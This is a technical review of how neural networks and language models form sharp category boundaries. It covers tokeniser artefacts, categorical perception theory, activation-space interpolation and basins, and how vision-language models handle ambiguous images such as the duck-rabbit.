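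In the second test the prompt was just a number. All the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021. The probable cause is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens before the network receives it. Pythia's tokeniser encodes numbers in a range below 2021 as one token each, but uses two tokens from 2021 onwards. The Llama and Mistral tokenisers split numbers regardless of how common they are, and those models showed no peak there.

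The shift in Pythia's output is real, but the network may not have learned any boundary between 2020 and 2021. Adding one to the number made a much larger change to the input, which went from one vector to two. An experimenter can check for this by listing the tokens at every value of the control parameter and seeing whether the number of tokens or the way the text is split changes near the peak. A second test is to move the supposed boundary. If "larger than 42" is changed to "larger than 57", a peak caused by the comparison should move to 57, while one caused by the tokeniser should stay where it was.

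A smaller peak between 2023 and 2024 appeared in both Mistral models and the base Llama model. Arnold and colleagues suggest it may reflect the dates of the training data, since the models came out in 2023 and 2024.

### Temperature and training steps

The same method works with other control parameters. Arnold and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and found peaks near 0.02 and 0.5. Below the first, the model almost always gave the same text, and above the second its text became random. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports the same critical temperature for Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) describes an artificial language with no apparent critical point. Temperature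 shifts have little bearing on categorisation, because temperature rescales the logits after the network has computed them. A crude model that picked words by overall frequency also showed the upper transition.

Changes during training are more relevant. Arnold and colleagues compared copies of a Pythia model saved every 1,000 training steps. With *L* = 6, the outputs changed most at the very start and again around step 80,000. With *L* = 1 and very short prompts such as "I" or "?", the change peaked sharply near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. These peaks were outliers like the one in the table, where the outputs changed at a single saved copy and returned almost to normal at the next. The weights of some attention layers also changed quickly around the same steps, but Arnold and colleagues leave open whether the two are connected.

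*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also looks for transitions in the text that a model produces during training. It tracks how unevenly words occur across samples and how far the counts depart from a random baseline. Both measures changed sharply at the same point, which the paper takes as evidence of a genuine reorganisation rather than an artefact of one metric. The agreement makes a metric artefact less likely, but both measures come from the same texts, so any abrupt change in the output could affect them together, even without a reorganisation inside the model.

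A more practical successor uses nearly tied answers to detect changes in a model's weights. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, show that as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to a small weight change grows without limit if two tokens tie for most likely, and vanishes if a single token is most likely. They call inputs with such ties border inputs. Using only the first word of each answer, they monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. One change matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. An ambiguous picture near its midpoint is much like a border input, so an unannounced update could move the shift being measured. Repeating the first few measurements at the end of an experiment checks for this with few extra queries.

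### Checks on the question and the labels

A model's answer depends on the wording of the question as well as the picture. Suppose a model has a slight bias towards the word "no", and an experimenter rotates a drawing from duck to rabbit. The model switches from "yes" to "no" at 24 degrees when asked "Is this a duck?", and from "no" to "yes" at 30 degrees when asked "Is this a rabbit?" Between the two angles it answers "no" to both. An experimenter who used only one question would put the boundary three degrees away from 27, the average of the two angles.

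Huang measured such biases in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models by reversing the questions, swapping the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 was towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards whichever option came second. GPT-5.6-Luna appeared almost unbiased when only the questions were reversed (−0.08), but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Reversing the question can therefore miss a bias, so a picture experiment should use neutral labels as well.

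Paraphrases and synonyms test whether the midpoint depends on the category itself or on the words used to name it. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) tried three pairs of labels for numbers on either side of 10: "small" and "large", "single-digit" and "multi-digit", and "one digit" and "two digits". The last pair gave the clearest results overall, with a sharp step at 10 in Gemma-2-9B. A flat curve under one pair of labels is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot distinguish the two categories.

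A shifted midpoint can be just as hard to interpret. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked the open vision-language model Qwen 2.5 7B to compare the sizes of two circles, one above the other. The model's logit difference rose roughly in a straight line with the difference in size, but the midpoint was off-centre, with a fitted probability of answering "BELOW" of only about 12.5 per cent when the circles were equal. The curve cannot show whether the network overestimated the upper circle or was biased against the word "BELOW". Repeating the task with "lower" or a neutral label would help to distinguish these explanations.

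Offering the model an option to abstain shows how much of a sharp boundary comes from forcing a choice. When Kumaran and colleagues did this, the models mostly withheld low-confidence answers, and accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent. On a duck-rabbit series, the same option might replace a single switching point with a wide band of "unsure" answers. The experimenter can also remove the options, ask neutrally for a description, and have a second model sort the descriptions into categories. Huang used a similar method to sort free-text decisions and included a category for "no clear commitment". Judge models from two families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers that both scored.

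Unambiguous control images should go through the same manipulation. If the label for a clear photograph of a duck also switches to "rabbit" at a rotation of 27 degrees, the rotation itself is disrupting the classifier, and the shift has little to do with ambiguity.

### Random draws are not switches

Suppose a model gives "duck" and "rabbit" a 50 per cent probability each, and an experimenter asks about the same picture in 50 separate conversations. The answers will change from one animal to the other about 24 or 25 times. None of these changes is a switch, because the answers are independent draws and shuffling them would lose no information. When a person watches the Necker cube, the order of the reports does matter, because one reading lasts for a while before the other replaces it.

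If each of *n* independent answers has the same probability *p* of being the first of two labels, the expected number of changes between consecutive answers is 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*n* − 1). A count clearly different from this suggests that something carries over between answers, such as earlier replies left in the conversation. Sweeps in both directions can reveal hysteresis, where the switching point depends on the direction of approach, only if there is carry-over of this kind.

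Kumaran and colleagues used deterministic models, so they had to vary irrelevant details of their pictures to get a range of responses. But setting the temperature to zero does not always remove the variation. On commercial services, the number of requests processed together can slightly change the model's arithmetic. Chauvin and colleagues found inputs that gave different first words when repeated at temperature zero on roughly three-quarters of the 131 services they tested.

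A single randomly chosen token can affect the rest of a long response because each token becomes context for those after it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such tokens in GPT-3.5's responses. At each token, they tried the likely alternatives and generated 30 continuations from each, which gave a distribution of final answers at every position. They then used a statistical model to test for abrupt changes in this distribution. In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". Almost all continuations from there ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. The share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from none in a coin-flip task to 63 per cent in a task about joining the last letters of names. Each response took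 about a million tokens to analyse, so the study covered only 30 questions per task.

The test can miss a flip between two readings of an ambiguous input because it measures only how far each distribution is from the one at the start of the answer. If a model starts at 50 per cent "duck", moves to 90 and then flips to 10, the distance is the same before and after the flip. Plotting the probability of each answer separately avoids the problem.

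## Do networks form sharp category boundaries internally?

A psychometric function can show where a model's answers change from "duck" to "rabbit", but the softmax can make that curve steep even when everything before it changes gradually. A steep curve therefore doesn't show that the activations also change faster near the boundary. To test whether they do, researchers have adapted methods from psychologists, who have studied much the same question in human hearing since the 1950s.

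### Categorical perception in people and small networks

In 1957 the speech researcher Alvin Liberman and three colleagues made a series of synthetic syllables that ran from "ba" to "da" in equal acoustic steps. They found that speakers of American English were better at telling a "ba" from a "da" than at telling two "ba"s apart, even when the acoustic difference was the same (described in Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2021, *Categorical Perception*). Later experiments found similar effects with musical intervals, colours between blue and green, and morphs between the faces of Kennedy and Clinton.

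Psychologists call this categorical perception, and it has three signs. The labels people give change sharply at some point in the series. People are best at telling neighbouring items apart at that point. The internal representation is also stretched there, so two items on either side of the boundary lie further apart in it than two items within a category that have the same spacing in the series.

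Researchers can measure distances directly in a network, but in people they have to infer the stretching from behaviour. This is risky because someone who remembered only the labels of two sounds would also do best on pairs that straddle the boundary. As *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* recounts, the psychologist Bob McMurray argued in 2022 that discrimination must therefore be better than the labels alone would predict, and that many reported cases fail this test.

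*Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues, 2018) measures the distances between a small network's internal representations of inputs before and after it learned two categories. Each input was a list of up to 100 values of +1 or −1, of which a few determined the category and the rest were random. The network first learned to reproduce its inputs without labels, then learned to sort them with feedback until it got 99 per cent right. Learning the categories increased the average distance between members of different categories and reduced the distance between members of the same category.

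The effect generally grew as fewer values determined the category. When many values differ between two categories, a network that only reproduces its inputs already separates them, so the labels add little. When few values differ, the network has to give those values more weight and suppress the others. But when very few values were relevant, the separation weakened again, because suppressing so many values shrank all the distances.

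### Why training should stretch the space near a boundary

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain the stretching as the best use of limited precision. Their theory assumes that a classifier's units are slightly noisy. Noise that makes a clear handwritten 4 resemble a different 4 does no harm, but the same amount of noise may change the answer if the digit could be a 4 or a 9. The classifier will therefore make fewer errors if its activations are more sensitive to small differences between inputs near the category boundary than elsewhere.

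They express this with two kinds of Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity that also underlies Arnold and colleagues' method. For a stimulus at position *x*, *F*<sub>code</sub>(*x*) is the sensitivity of the activations to a small change in *x*, and *F*<sub>cat</sub>(*x*) is the sensitivity of the category probabilities. When a layer has many units, the cost of imprecision is approximately

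$$\text{cost} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Big\langle F_{\text{cat}}(x)\,/\,F_{\text{code}}(x)\Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over all stimuli. The cost is highest where the category changes quickly but the activations don't.

Suppose half of all stimuli lie near a boundary, where *F*<sub>cat</sub> is 0.25, and half lie well inside a category, where it is 0.01. If *F*<sub>code</sub> is 1 everywhere, the loss is 0.065. If *F*<sub>code</sub> can vary but must still average 1, the loss is lowest, at 0.045, when *F*<sub>code</sub> is 1.67 near the boundary and 0.33 inside. An ideal observer's ability to tell two neighbouring stimuli apart is proportional to the square root of *F*<sub>code</sub>, so it would rise by 29 per cent near the boundary and fall by 42 per cent inside, which is the pattern of categorical perception.

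Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, extend the argument to networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They show that minimising the average loss requires the last layer to estimate the category probabilities as well as it can from the activations it receives. It also requires the earlier layers to maximise the mutual information between activations and categories, which is how much the activations reveal about the category. In wide networks with little noise, maximising this information makes *F*<sub>code</sub> follow *F*<sub>cat</sub>. The paper illustrates the match with simple artificial categories and handwritten digits.

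In the extension, *F*<sub>cat</sub> usually peaks near the boundary, not exactly on it. For two categories it has the same form as the Fisher information of two competing answers, *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared slope of the log odds, except that *p* is now the true probability of a category, not the model's. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at the boundary. If the log odds are still getting steeper there, the product peaks slightly towards the steeper side. If both categories are bell-shaped with the same spread, the log odds follow a straight line and the peak falls exactly on the boundary. The displacement is typically small, but finding the greatest internal stretching slightly to one side of the point where the answers change does not count against the theory.

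The theory describes an ideal network adapted to the whole distribution of stimuli, whereas a real network learns from a finite sample. The theory also relies on noise, which most networks lack when in use. Dropout, a common training method that randomly disables units, adds some noise, but only during training. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ordinary training produces the stretching.

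### Layer by layer along a series of images

Testing this requires pictures between a 4 and a 9 that still look like digits. Averaging the pixels would only superimpose one digit on the other. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021) instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into short codes and reconstructs them. They moved in small steps from the code for a 4 to the code for a 9 and turned the code at each step back into a picture. They then gave these pictures to a separate classifier and measured the distance between its activations for neighbouring pictures.

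Before training, the distances were roughly the same all along the series. After training, they peaked clearly where the classifier's answer changed from 4 to 9. The untrained network serves as a control, because uneven steps between the pictures would probably have produced a peak before training too. In a classifier with three hidden layers, the distances averaged over many pairs of digits peaked in every layer, and more strongly in deeper layers.

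The change between categories was more gradual with photographs. The researchers trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, to tell cats from dogs. It was about 95 per cent accurate. They tested it on a loop of 28 generated images that went from one dog to a cat, then to another cat, another dog and back to the first dog. The loop included changes within each category as well as between the two.

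In the first convolutional layers, the difference between neighbouring images was largest where a tongue appeared, which is irrelevant to the category. The last convolutional layers responded to changes within a category, but the differences had clear peaks between cats and dogs. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring images differed almost only when they were on opposite sides of the boundary. VGG16, a larger network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, showed the same trend with depth. Its first layers separated the categories barely better than those of an untrained copy.

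*Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result using a different measure. It calculates how much a network enlarges a tiny patch of input space around a given picture. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the input values, the magnification is √det(*J*ᵀ*J*), leaving out any directions that the network flattens completely. In a trained ResNet-34 image classifier, magnification was greatest near the boundaries between categories such as horse and frog, and the difference from other regions was larger in deeper layers.

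The stretching followed the network's own boundaries, including those in the wrong place. It did not appear between three correctly classified pictures of the same category. Most of these measurements used straight blends of pixels, which do not look like real photographs. But in one check, ambiguous handwritten digits from a generative model had higher magnification on average than clean ones. Ambiguous inputs can therefore land in the stretched areas, at least in a small classifier.

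Training without category labels gives mixed results. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found the expansion in a network trained with the Barlow Twins method but no clear pattern in one trained with SimCLR, possibly because SimCLR rescales its activations in a way that makes the measure unsuitable. *Sylber* (2024) describes a speech model that learns syllable-like units from raw audio. On inputs interpolated between two rhyming words, its representations had a clear boundary, while those of HuBERT, an earlier speech model, had a less distinct one. The theory predicts expansion in networks that learn to classify, but networks that learn something else may not show it.

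### Numbers on either side of 10 and 100

Language models are an awkward case because they mostly learn to predict text rather than to sort inputs into named categories. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* looked for stretching between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100, where the number of digits changes. It tested six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families.

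For the first boundary, the study placed each number from 4 to 20 in four sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and averaged the activations at each layer. It then compared the distances between numbers with two templates. In the continuous template, the distance between two numbers is the difference between their logarithms. The boundary template adds 1 if the numbers differ in digit count:

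$$d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j| + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{different digit count}], \qquad \lambda = 1$$

With natural logarithms, the distance between 8 and 9 is 0.12 in both templates. The distance between 9 and 10 is 0.11 in the continuous template and 1.11 in the boundary template. The table shows the boundary template's rank correlation with the measured distances minus the continuous template's. Each entry gives the range across the six models, with each model's result averaged over the middle layers used for the main test.

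| Items | Boundary tested | Advantage of the boundary template |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 4 to 20 | 10 | 0.023 to 0.087 |
| Numbers from 70 to 130 | 100 | 0.162 to 0.476 |
| Numbers from 11 to 19 | 15 (control) | negative in all six |
| Numbers from 130 to 170 | 150 (control) | 0.012 to 0.042 |
| Temperatures from −20 to 100 °C | about 22 °C (cold to hot) | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| Invented words in a stated order | the position of 10 | 0.004 to 0.017 |
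| Invented words with no order | the position of 10 | −0.023 to 0.004 |

At both 10 and 100, the boundary template fit best in every one of these middle layers in all six models. This is consistent with a more direct measure, in which the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as the average step elsewhere, while steps around 15 were close to average.

The study concludes that the stretching comes mainly from how numbers are written, not from knowledge of a category. Its main evidence is that the familiar categories "hot" and "cold" produced no stretching. This evidence is weak because the boundary between hot and cold is vague, and the temperatures included minus signs and changes in digit count, which could have hidden a small effect at 22 degrees. The added distance in the template was also fixed at 1, which is large when the logarithms of 4 and 20 differ by only 1.6. A slight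 stretch might therefore match this template less well than one with no stretch.

Most of the models' tokenisers use an extra token for 10, so the change in format is present in the input itself, as it was for the years in Arnold and colleagues' experiment. Llama's tokeniser, however, encodes 9 and 10 as one token each, so the model receives one vector for each number and has no digits to count. Its activations were still stretched at 10, so it must have learned the difference from how the two tokens occur in text. The study similarly attributes the effect to the statistics of digit strings in the training data. It is therefore hard to treat written format and learning as rival explanations here.

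All the models had stretched activations, but only Gemma and Qwen showed a usable boundary when asked about the number of digits. Gemma's answers changed at 10, and Qwen's at 11 or 12. The stretching may still have affected other answers. When the models had to say which of two numbers was larger, five of the six had a larger logit difference for pairs that straddled the boundary than for equally distant pairs that did not.

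To test whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses the stretched dimension, an experimenter found a direction that separated numbers below 10 from the rest and pushed the activations along it. The largest push changed the model's confidence about which number was larger by 0.62 logits at layer 5, but by only 0.018 at layer 16, where the stretching was well developed. The effect of random pushes also fell, but only from 0.009 to 0.002, so most of the drop was specific to this direction. Evidently, a boundary does not always affect the answer at the layer where it is most visible.

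### Moving activations instead of inputs

Text has no intermediate steps between two words, but activations do. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, made use of this with pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They took the activations at the last word after the first layer, *A* for one prompt and *B* for the other, and ran the rest of the model from 50 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them. The quantity they measured was

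$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F_{p_A}(A) - F_{p_A}(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert_2$$

Here α runs from 0 at *A* to 1 at *B*. The function *F* gives the activations after the last layer at the final position when the model runs on prompt *p<sub>A</sub>* with the substituted activation. Because the two prompts differ only in their last word, setting α to 1 reproduces the model's normal run on the second prompt.

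With three pairs of prompts that call for different continuations, the output of a small Qwen2 model hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The difference between the logits for the two most likely next words followed a similar curve, so the jump also appeared in the model's predictions. With three pairs of similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that the activation space contains stable regions, within which small changes in the activations make little difference to the output, and that similar prompts tend to share a region. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because those models make finer predictions about similar prompts.

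The researchers then measured 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from books, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models gave almost straight lines, and the jumps became steeper with training and model size. The jumps were gentler when the interpolation started after layer 7 instead of layer 1. These pairs are less clean than the first ones because the activation from one prompt goes into the context of another, so even α = 1 is a mixture that no single text produces.

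Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but mention Gemma as an exception, without giving details. This exception does not seem to be general, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found flat stretches in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the activation after layer 2 towards a chosen direction, kept its length constant, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. The two results could differ because of the version of Gemma or the method.

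*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) finds large regions in the space of a network's weights where the outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly so. In one small network, the weights could move about 300 times as far in directions that follow these regions as in ordinary directions before the outputs changed noticeably. This does not show that the outputs are stable when the weights stay fixed and the activations move. The result is more relevant to shifts during training, because large changes in the weights need not change any answer on that dataset, though an ambiguous picture outside it could still change category.

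### How many gradual layers make a sharp jump

The jumps can build up gradually over many layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large, an older language model, and recorded every layer after the substitution. Each layer made the flat stretches a little flatter and the jump a little sharper, so the sharpness depended mainly on the number of layers between the substitution and the measurement. The flat stretches disappeared when they froze the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, but freezing the outputs of the attention blocks hardly changed the curves.

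This effect can turn a small difference between two points into a large one, even when no single layer makes an abrupt change. Let *t* be how far a point lies along the path from *A* to *B*, and suppose each layer multiplies the log odds, ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)), by 1.2. One layer moves a point from 0.45 to 0.44, which would be easy to miss, but twenty layers move it to 0.0005. Two points that start at 0.49 and 0.51 are at 0.18 and 0.82 after twenty layers.

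Late-layer activations can jump when a network changes its answer, even if nothing in the network reorganises. Suppose someone rotates the duck-rabbit image and finds that activations at a late layer barely change up to 26 degrees, jump between 26 and 28 as the answer changes, and then barely change again. A reorganisation could produce this pattern, but so could a fixed category boundary if training had already stretched the distances across it. The simple account of a threshold crossing, in which every layer drifts evenly past the boundary, therefore doesn't cover every case without reorganisation, because early layers may drift evenly while late ones jump.

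If the weights and context stay the same, an ordinary feed-forward network or transformer gives each picture one fixed vector at each layer, so the distance between any two pictures' vectors is also fixed. Rotating the duck-rabbit changes which vector the network produces, but not the distances between vectors. A rotation experiment alone can therefore reveal a stretched boundary but not a reorganisation. The distances can change only if something else varies, such as the context, the weights or the running state of a recurrent network.

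Some directions cross the boundary more easily than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared directions that represent a concept, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home", with mixtures of two such directions. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the push along each direction, as a fraction of the push needed to leave the flat stretch using that direction alone. The combinations that were just large enough followed

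$$s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} = 1$$

If *p* is 2, only the overall size of the push matters. For random directions *p* was close to 2, and for concept directions its median was 2.3. At 2.3, an equal mixture has to be about 5 per cent larger than a push along one concept to have the same effect. This small difference was consistent across the six models and suggests that later layers are especially sensitive to directions that carry meaning. The researchers favour the explanation that the network is correcting errors while preserving meaningful signals, but acknowledge that the flat stretches may reflect a more general robustness learned in training.

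### Whether real inputs ever reach the boundary

A point halfway between two activations may be a state that the model never enters on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this can happen. If all the natural activations for a category lie within a circle of radius *r*, with one at the right-hand edge and another at the top, a patch that combines the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point 1.41*r* from the centre, outside the circle. The researchers found such departures from natural activations with three common kinds of intervention, including reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder.

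Activations outside the natural range can be harmless, for example if the next layer's weights cancel the unnatural part. But they can also trigger pathways that ordinary inputs never use. This is hard to notice because the output may still be the expected one. In an interpolation experiment, the jump might then show how the network handles strange inputs rather than how it separates two ordinary ones.

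The midpoint between two vectors of equal length at right angles is only 71 per cent as long as either of them, and this shorter length could cause the jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim corrected for length and still found the jumps, which rules out that explanation. However, the midpoint's direction may still be unnatural.

Studies that compare real activations with artificial ones support this concern. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features and found that they lacked the flat stretches that surround real ones. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues studied recent Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved along circles through pairs of activations and measured how fast the output changed several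 layers later. They usually found a barrier, a stretch where the output changed quickly, between two real activations, but generally not between two artificial ones with similar statistics. In every model, a randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair at least 94 per cent of the time.

The real activations in these experiments lay in the calm areas, which the paper calls basins, with the barriers between them. A straight line from one basin to another therefore passes through regions that ordinary text seems to avoid. The boundary is still a real property of the network, but it is uncertain whether any ordinary input takes the network across it gradually.

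Steering a single activation can be enough to move a model from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for answers that comply with a request and another for refusals. When they pushed the activation at the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer. The activations for the following tokens fell into the refusal basin without any further push, probably in part because the context now included the opening words of the refusal.

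A larger test used basins for English and Chinese. The usual method adds a vector of fixed strength to make the model continue an English text in Chinese. The new method instead adjusted the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the calmest point of the neighbouring basin. On text from outside the tuning set, 77.9 per cent of next tokens were in Chinese, compared with 74.8 per cent using the fixed strength. This is evidence that the basins affect the output, although adapting the strength to each token is an advantage regardless of the target.

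None of these language-model experiments used ambiguous prompts, so it is unclear whether an ambiguous word would lie in the basin of the likelier reading, near a barrier, or in a basin of its own. Finlayson and colleagues expect the geometry to be more complicated for very similar activations, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts, which may lie along a continuous surface. Adding clues one at a time to an ambiguous word's context would create a series of such slightly different contexts.

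## When a model reports one reading of an ambiguous picture, what happens to the other?

When a vision-language model describes the duck-rabbit as "a duck", the rabbit reading may have been lost in the vision encoder, or it may have reached the language model and been left out of the answer. Researchers have looked for signs of both readings in a model's activations while it names only one. They have also altered the picture, the question and the activations to see what makes the model report the other reading.

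### Default readings and the effect of wording

The early work looked only at outputs. Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, collected 29 ambiguous pictures and tested twelve models, which newer systems have long since overtaken. For each picture, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to two labels, one for each reading. Most models strongly favoured one reading by default: two faces over a vase, a duck over a rabbit, and a cube seen from above over one seen from below.

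Changing the brightness or adding a tint made little difference to most models. Rotation had more effect, and rewording the prompt could matter even more, although this was clearer within individual models than in the average. Replacing a label with a synonym usually mattered little, but there was an exception for a picture that shows either a grimacing face or a beggar. When "panhandler" replaced "beggar" as the label, the models strongly preferred the face, probably because "panhandler" is a much rarer word.

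That example points to a weakness in the method, which is that a label's probability depends on how common its words are as well as on what the picture shows. At full strength the tint left only a single flat colour, yet most models kept similar preferences, which can't have come from the drawing. Some of the "default readings" may therefore be preferences between words. An experimenter can check by first measuring a model's preference between the labels for a blank image, then attributing only the remainder to the picture.

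There was less evidence comparing the models with people. Three students said which reading of each picture they saw first, and their answers matched the models' preferences only to a limited extent. Panagopoulou and colleagues also used eight versions of the vase-and-faces picture from an earlier experiment with 70 people. Some versions had made those people favour the vase, but the models did not favour it.

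### A few degrees of rotation

A fixed preference for one word can move the point at which a model switches, but it can't make the answer reverse as the picture turns, so rotation is a better test of whether the model is using the picture. Takatsuki and colleagues asked models to list every animal in the image, began the answer with "I see a", and measured the probability of each possible next token. They tested five models from the LLaVA family, which share a vision encoder design called CLIP, and four from other families.

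All five LLaVA models favoured the duck when shown a widely used version of the duck-rabbit in its normal orientation. A slight rotation made the rabbit more likely in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The other models' responses also changed with rotation, but the angle and sharpness of the reversal varied considerably.

The duck-rabbit is so famous that a model might have learned about it from its training data. None of the models identified it as an illusion when asked to describe it, but the researchers also made 50 new pictures with an image generator, each meant to look like a duck's head one way up and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn. They selected these from 100 candidates, keeping those that a separate model named correctly at least four times out of five in both orientations.

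The preferred reading reversed at some angle for 40 to 44 of the 50 pictures in the LLaVA models, and for 37 to 41 in the other models. A picture counted only if it gave a usable psychometric function, with several angles clearly on each side of the midpoint. The analysis of behaviour near the boundary included only these pictures, so its results apply only to pictures that flip. Rotating a second set of pictures, which showed a duck and a rabbit side by side in the same style, produced no reversal, so the flip was not a general effect of turning the image.

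A red circle drawn near the duck's beak also made duck answers more likely, and one near the rabbit's mouth made rabbit answers more likely. The researchers mapped the circle's effect at different places on the duck-rabbit, and the result resembled a map of where people look when they report each animal. All five LLaVA models showed this pattern, but Qwen2-VL and InstructBLIP did not clearly do so. The LLaVA models may agree partly because they share an encoder.

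### One animal or two

LLaVA-1.5-7B can name two animals, but it usually names only one when the picture is ambiguous. Takatsuki and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations instead of picking one at random, and had another model count the animals named in each. Near the switching point, continuations that named more than one animal received only about 10 per cent of the probability. For the side-by-side pictures, they received at least 98 per cent.

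Giving a single answer is also a default that the question's wording can weaken. Adding "There are two animals." to the question raised the share for several animals to between 37 and 56 per cent in the two LLaVA-1.5 models. The effect was much smaller in several other models and almost absent in Qwen2-VL, SmolVLM and IDEFICS2.

One explanation is that the model treats the drawing as a single object and so gives it a single name. When asked how many objects the image contained, all five LLaVA models answered "1" for the duck-rabbit with a probability of at least 0.88, and "2" for the side-by-side pictures with a probability of at least 0.87. Answering "1" for the duck-rabbit is sensible, since the same lines form both the bill and the ears.

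A picture of a raven and a bear is a better test because one animal can be the figure and the other the background. The LLaVA models gave different counts for this picture.

| Model | Probability of answering "1" | Share of continuations naming several animals |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.18 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.35 | 43% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 45% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0% |
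| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.84 | 0% |

The models that assigned the highest probability to "1" object never named two animals. But five related models and one picture can only suggest a connection, and among the first three models, the share of answers naming two animals does not fall steadily as the probability of "1" rises.

To test for a causal link, the researchers copied image-token embeddings, one at a time, from the run on the side-by-side picture into the run on the ambiguous picture. They measured whether each replacement pushed the count from "1" towards "2", and whether it made "and" more likely than a full stop after the first animal. Replacing any one of a small set of tokens had both effects. Most of these were not the tokens with the strongest evidence for a bird or a rabbit, so the model's representation of the number of objects appears to be partly separate from its representation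 of their identity.

The experiment does not show that the count determines how many animals the model names, because both answers may depend on the same information about whether a second object is present. In Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, some tokens strongly affected "and" while hardly changing the count, so something else must contribute too.

The tendency to name one animal affects how researchers should measure uncertainty. They commonly sample many answers and see how much they differ. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that this underestimates uncertainty about ambiguous images, because overconfident visual embeddings make the answers too similar. Their method keeps the question fixed, makes small changes to the image, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Which change is used probably matters, since a tint had little effect in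 the 2024 survey. For the duck-rabbit, a few small rotations would reveal far more than a change of colour.

### Two readings compete inside the language model

When a model names one animal, evidence for the other can remain. Takatsuki and colleagues calculated how much each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B added to the logits for "bird" and for "rabb", the first part of "rabbit". Both logits rose sharply from around layer 20 and continued to compete until the output. Between layers 20 and 26, most of the contribution from attention came from the image tokens.

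Each attention block has several parallel parts, called heads, that draw on different positions. Some of the heads that favoured "bird" or "rabbit" attended to different parts of the drawing, with each part supporting one of the animals. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the image tokens, they also found that some patches gave "bird" a probability above 0.1 in at least one layer, while others did so for "rabbit".

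They then set the embeddings of the patches for one animal to zero. The probability of naming that animal fell almost to nothing, which is good evidence that the model depends on those patches. But zero embeddings are unusual inputs, so some of the drop could come from disrupting the model in general. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen patches would show how much.

Rotation and the red circle changed the balance between the two sets of patches. As the duck-rabbit turned from −5 to +5 degrees, the number of bird patches minus the number of rabbit patches broadly followed the final logit difference, as expected if the shift is a threshold crossing.

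The patch counts are too crude to show whether the evidence changes evenly. A patch is counted only if its probability exceeds 0.1, so the count can jump when the underlying activations have barely changed. The vision encoder might also have a stretched boundary like the one Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found in image classifiers. Measuring the distance between the encoder's activations at neighbouring angles would show whether the evidence already changes abruptly before it reaches the language model.

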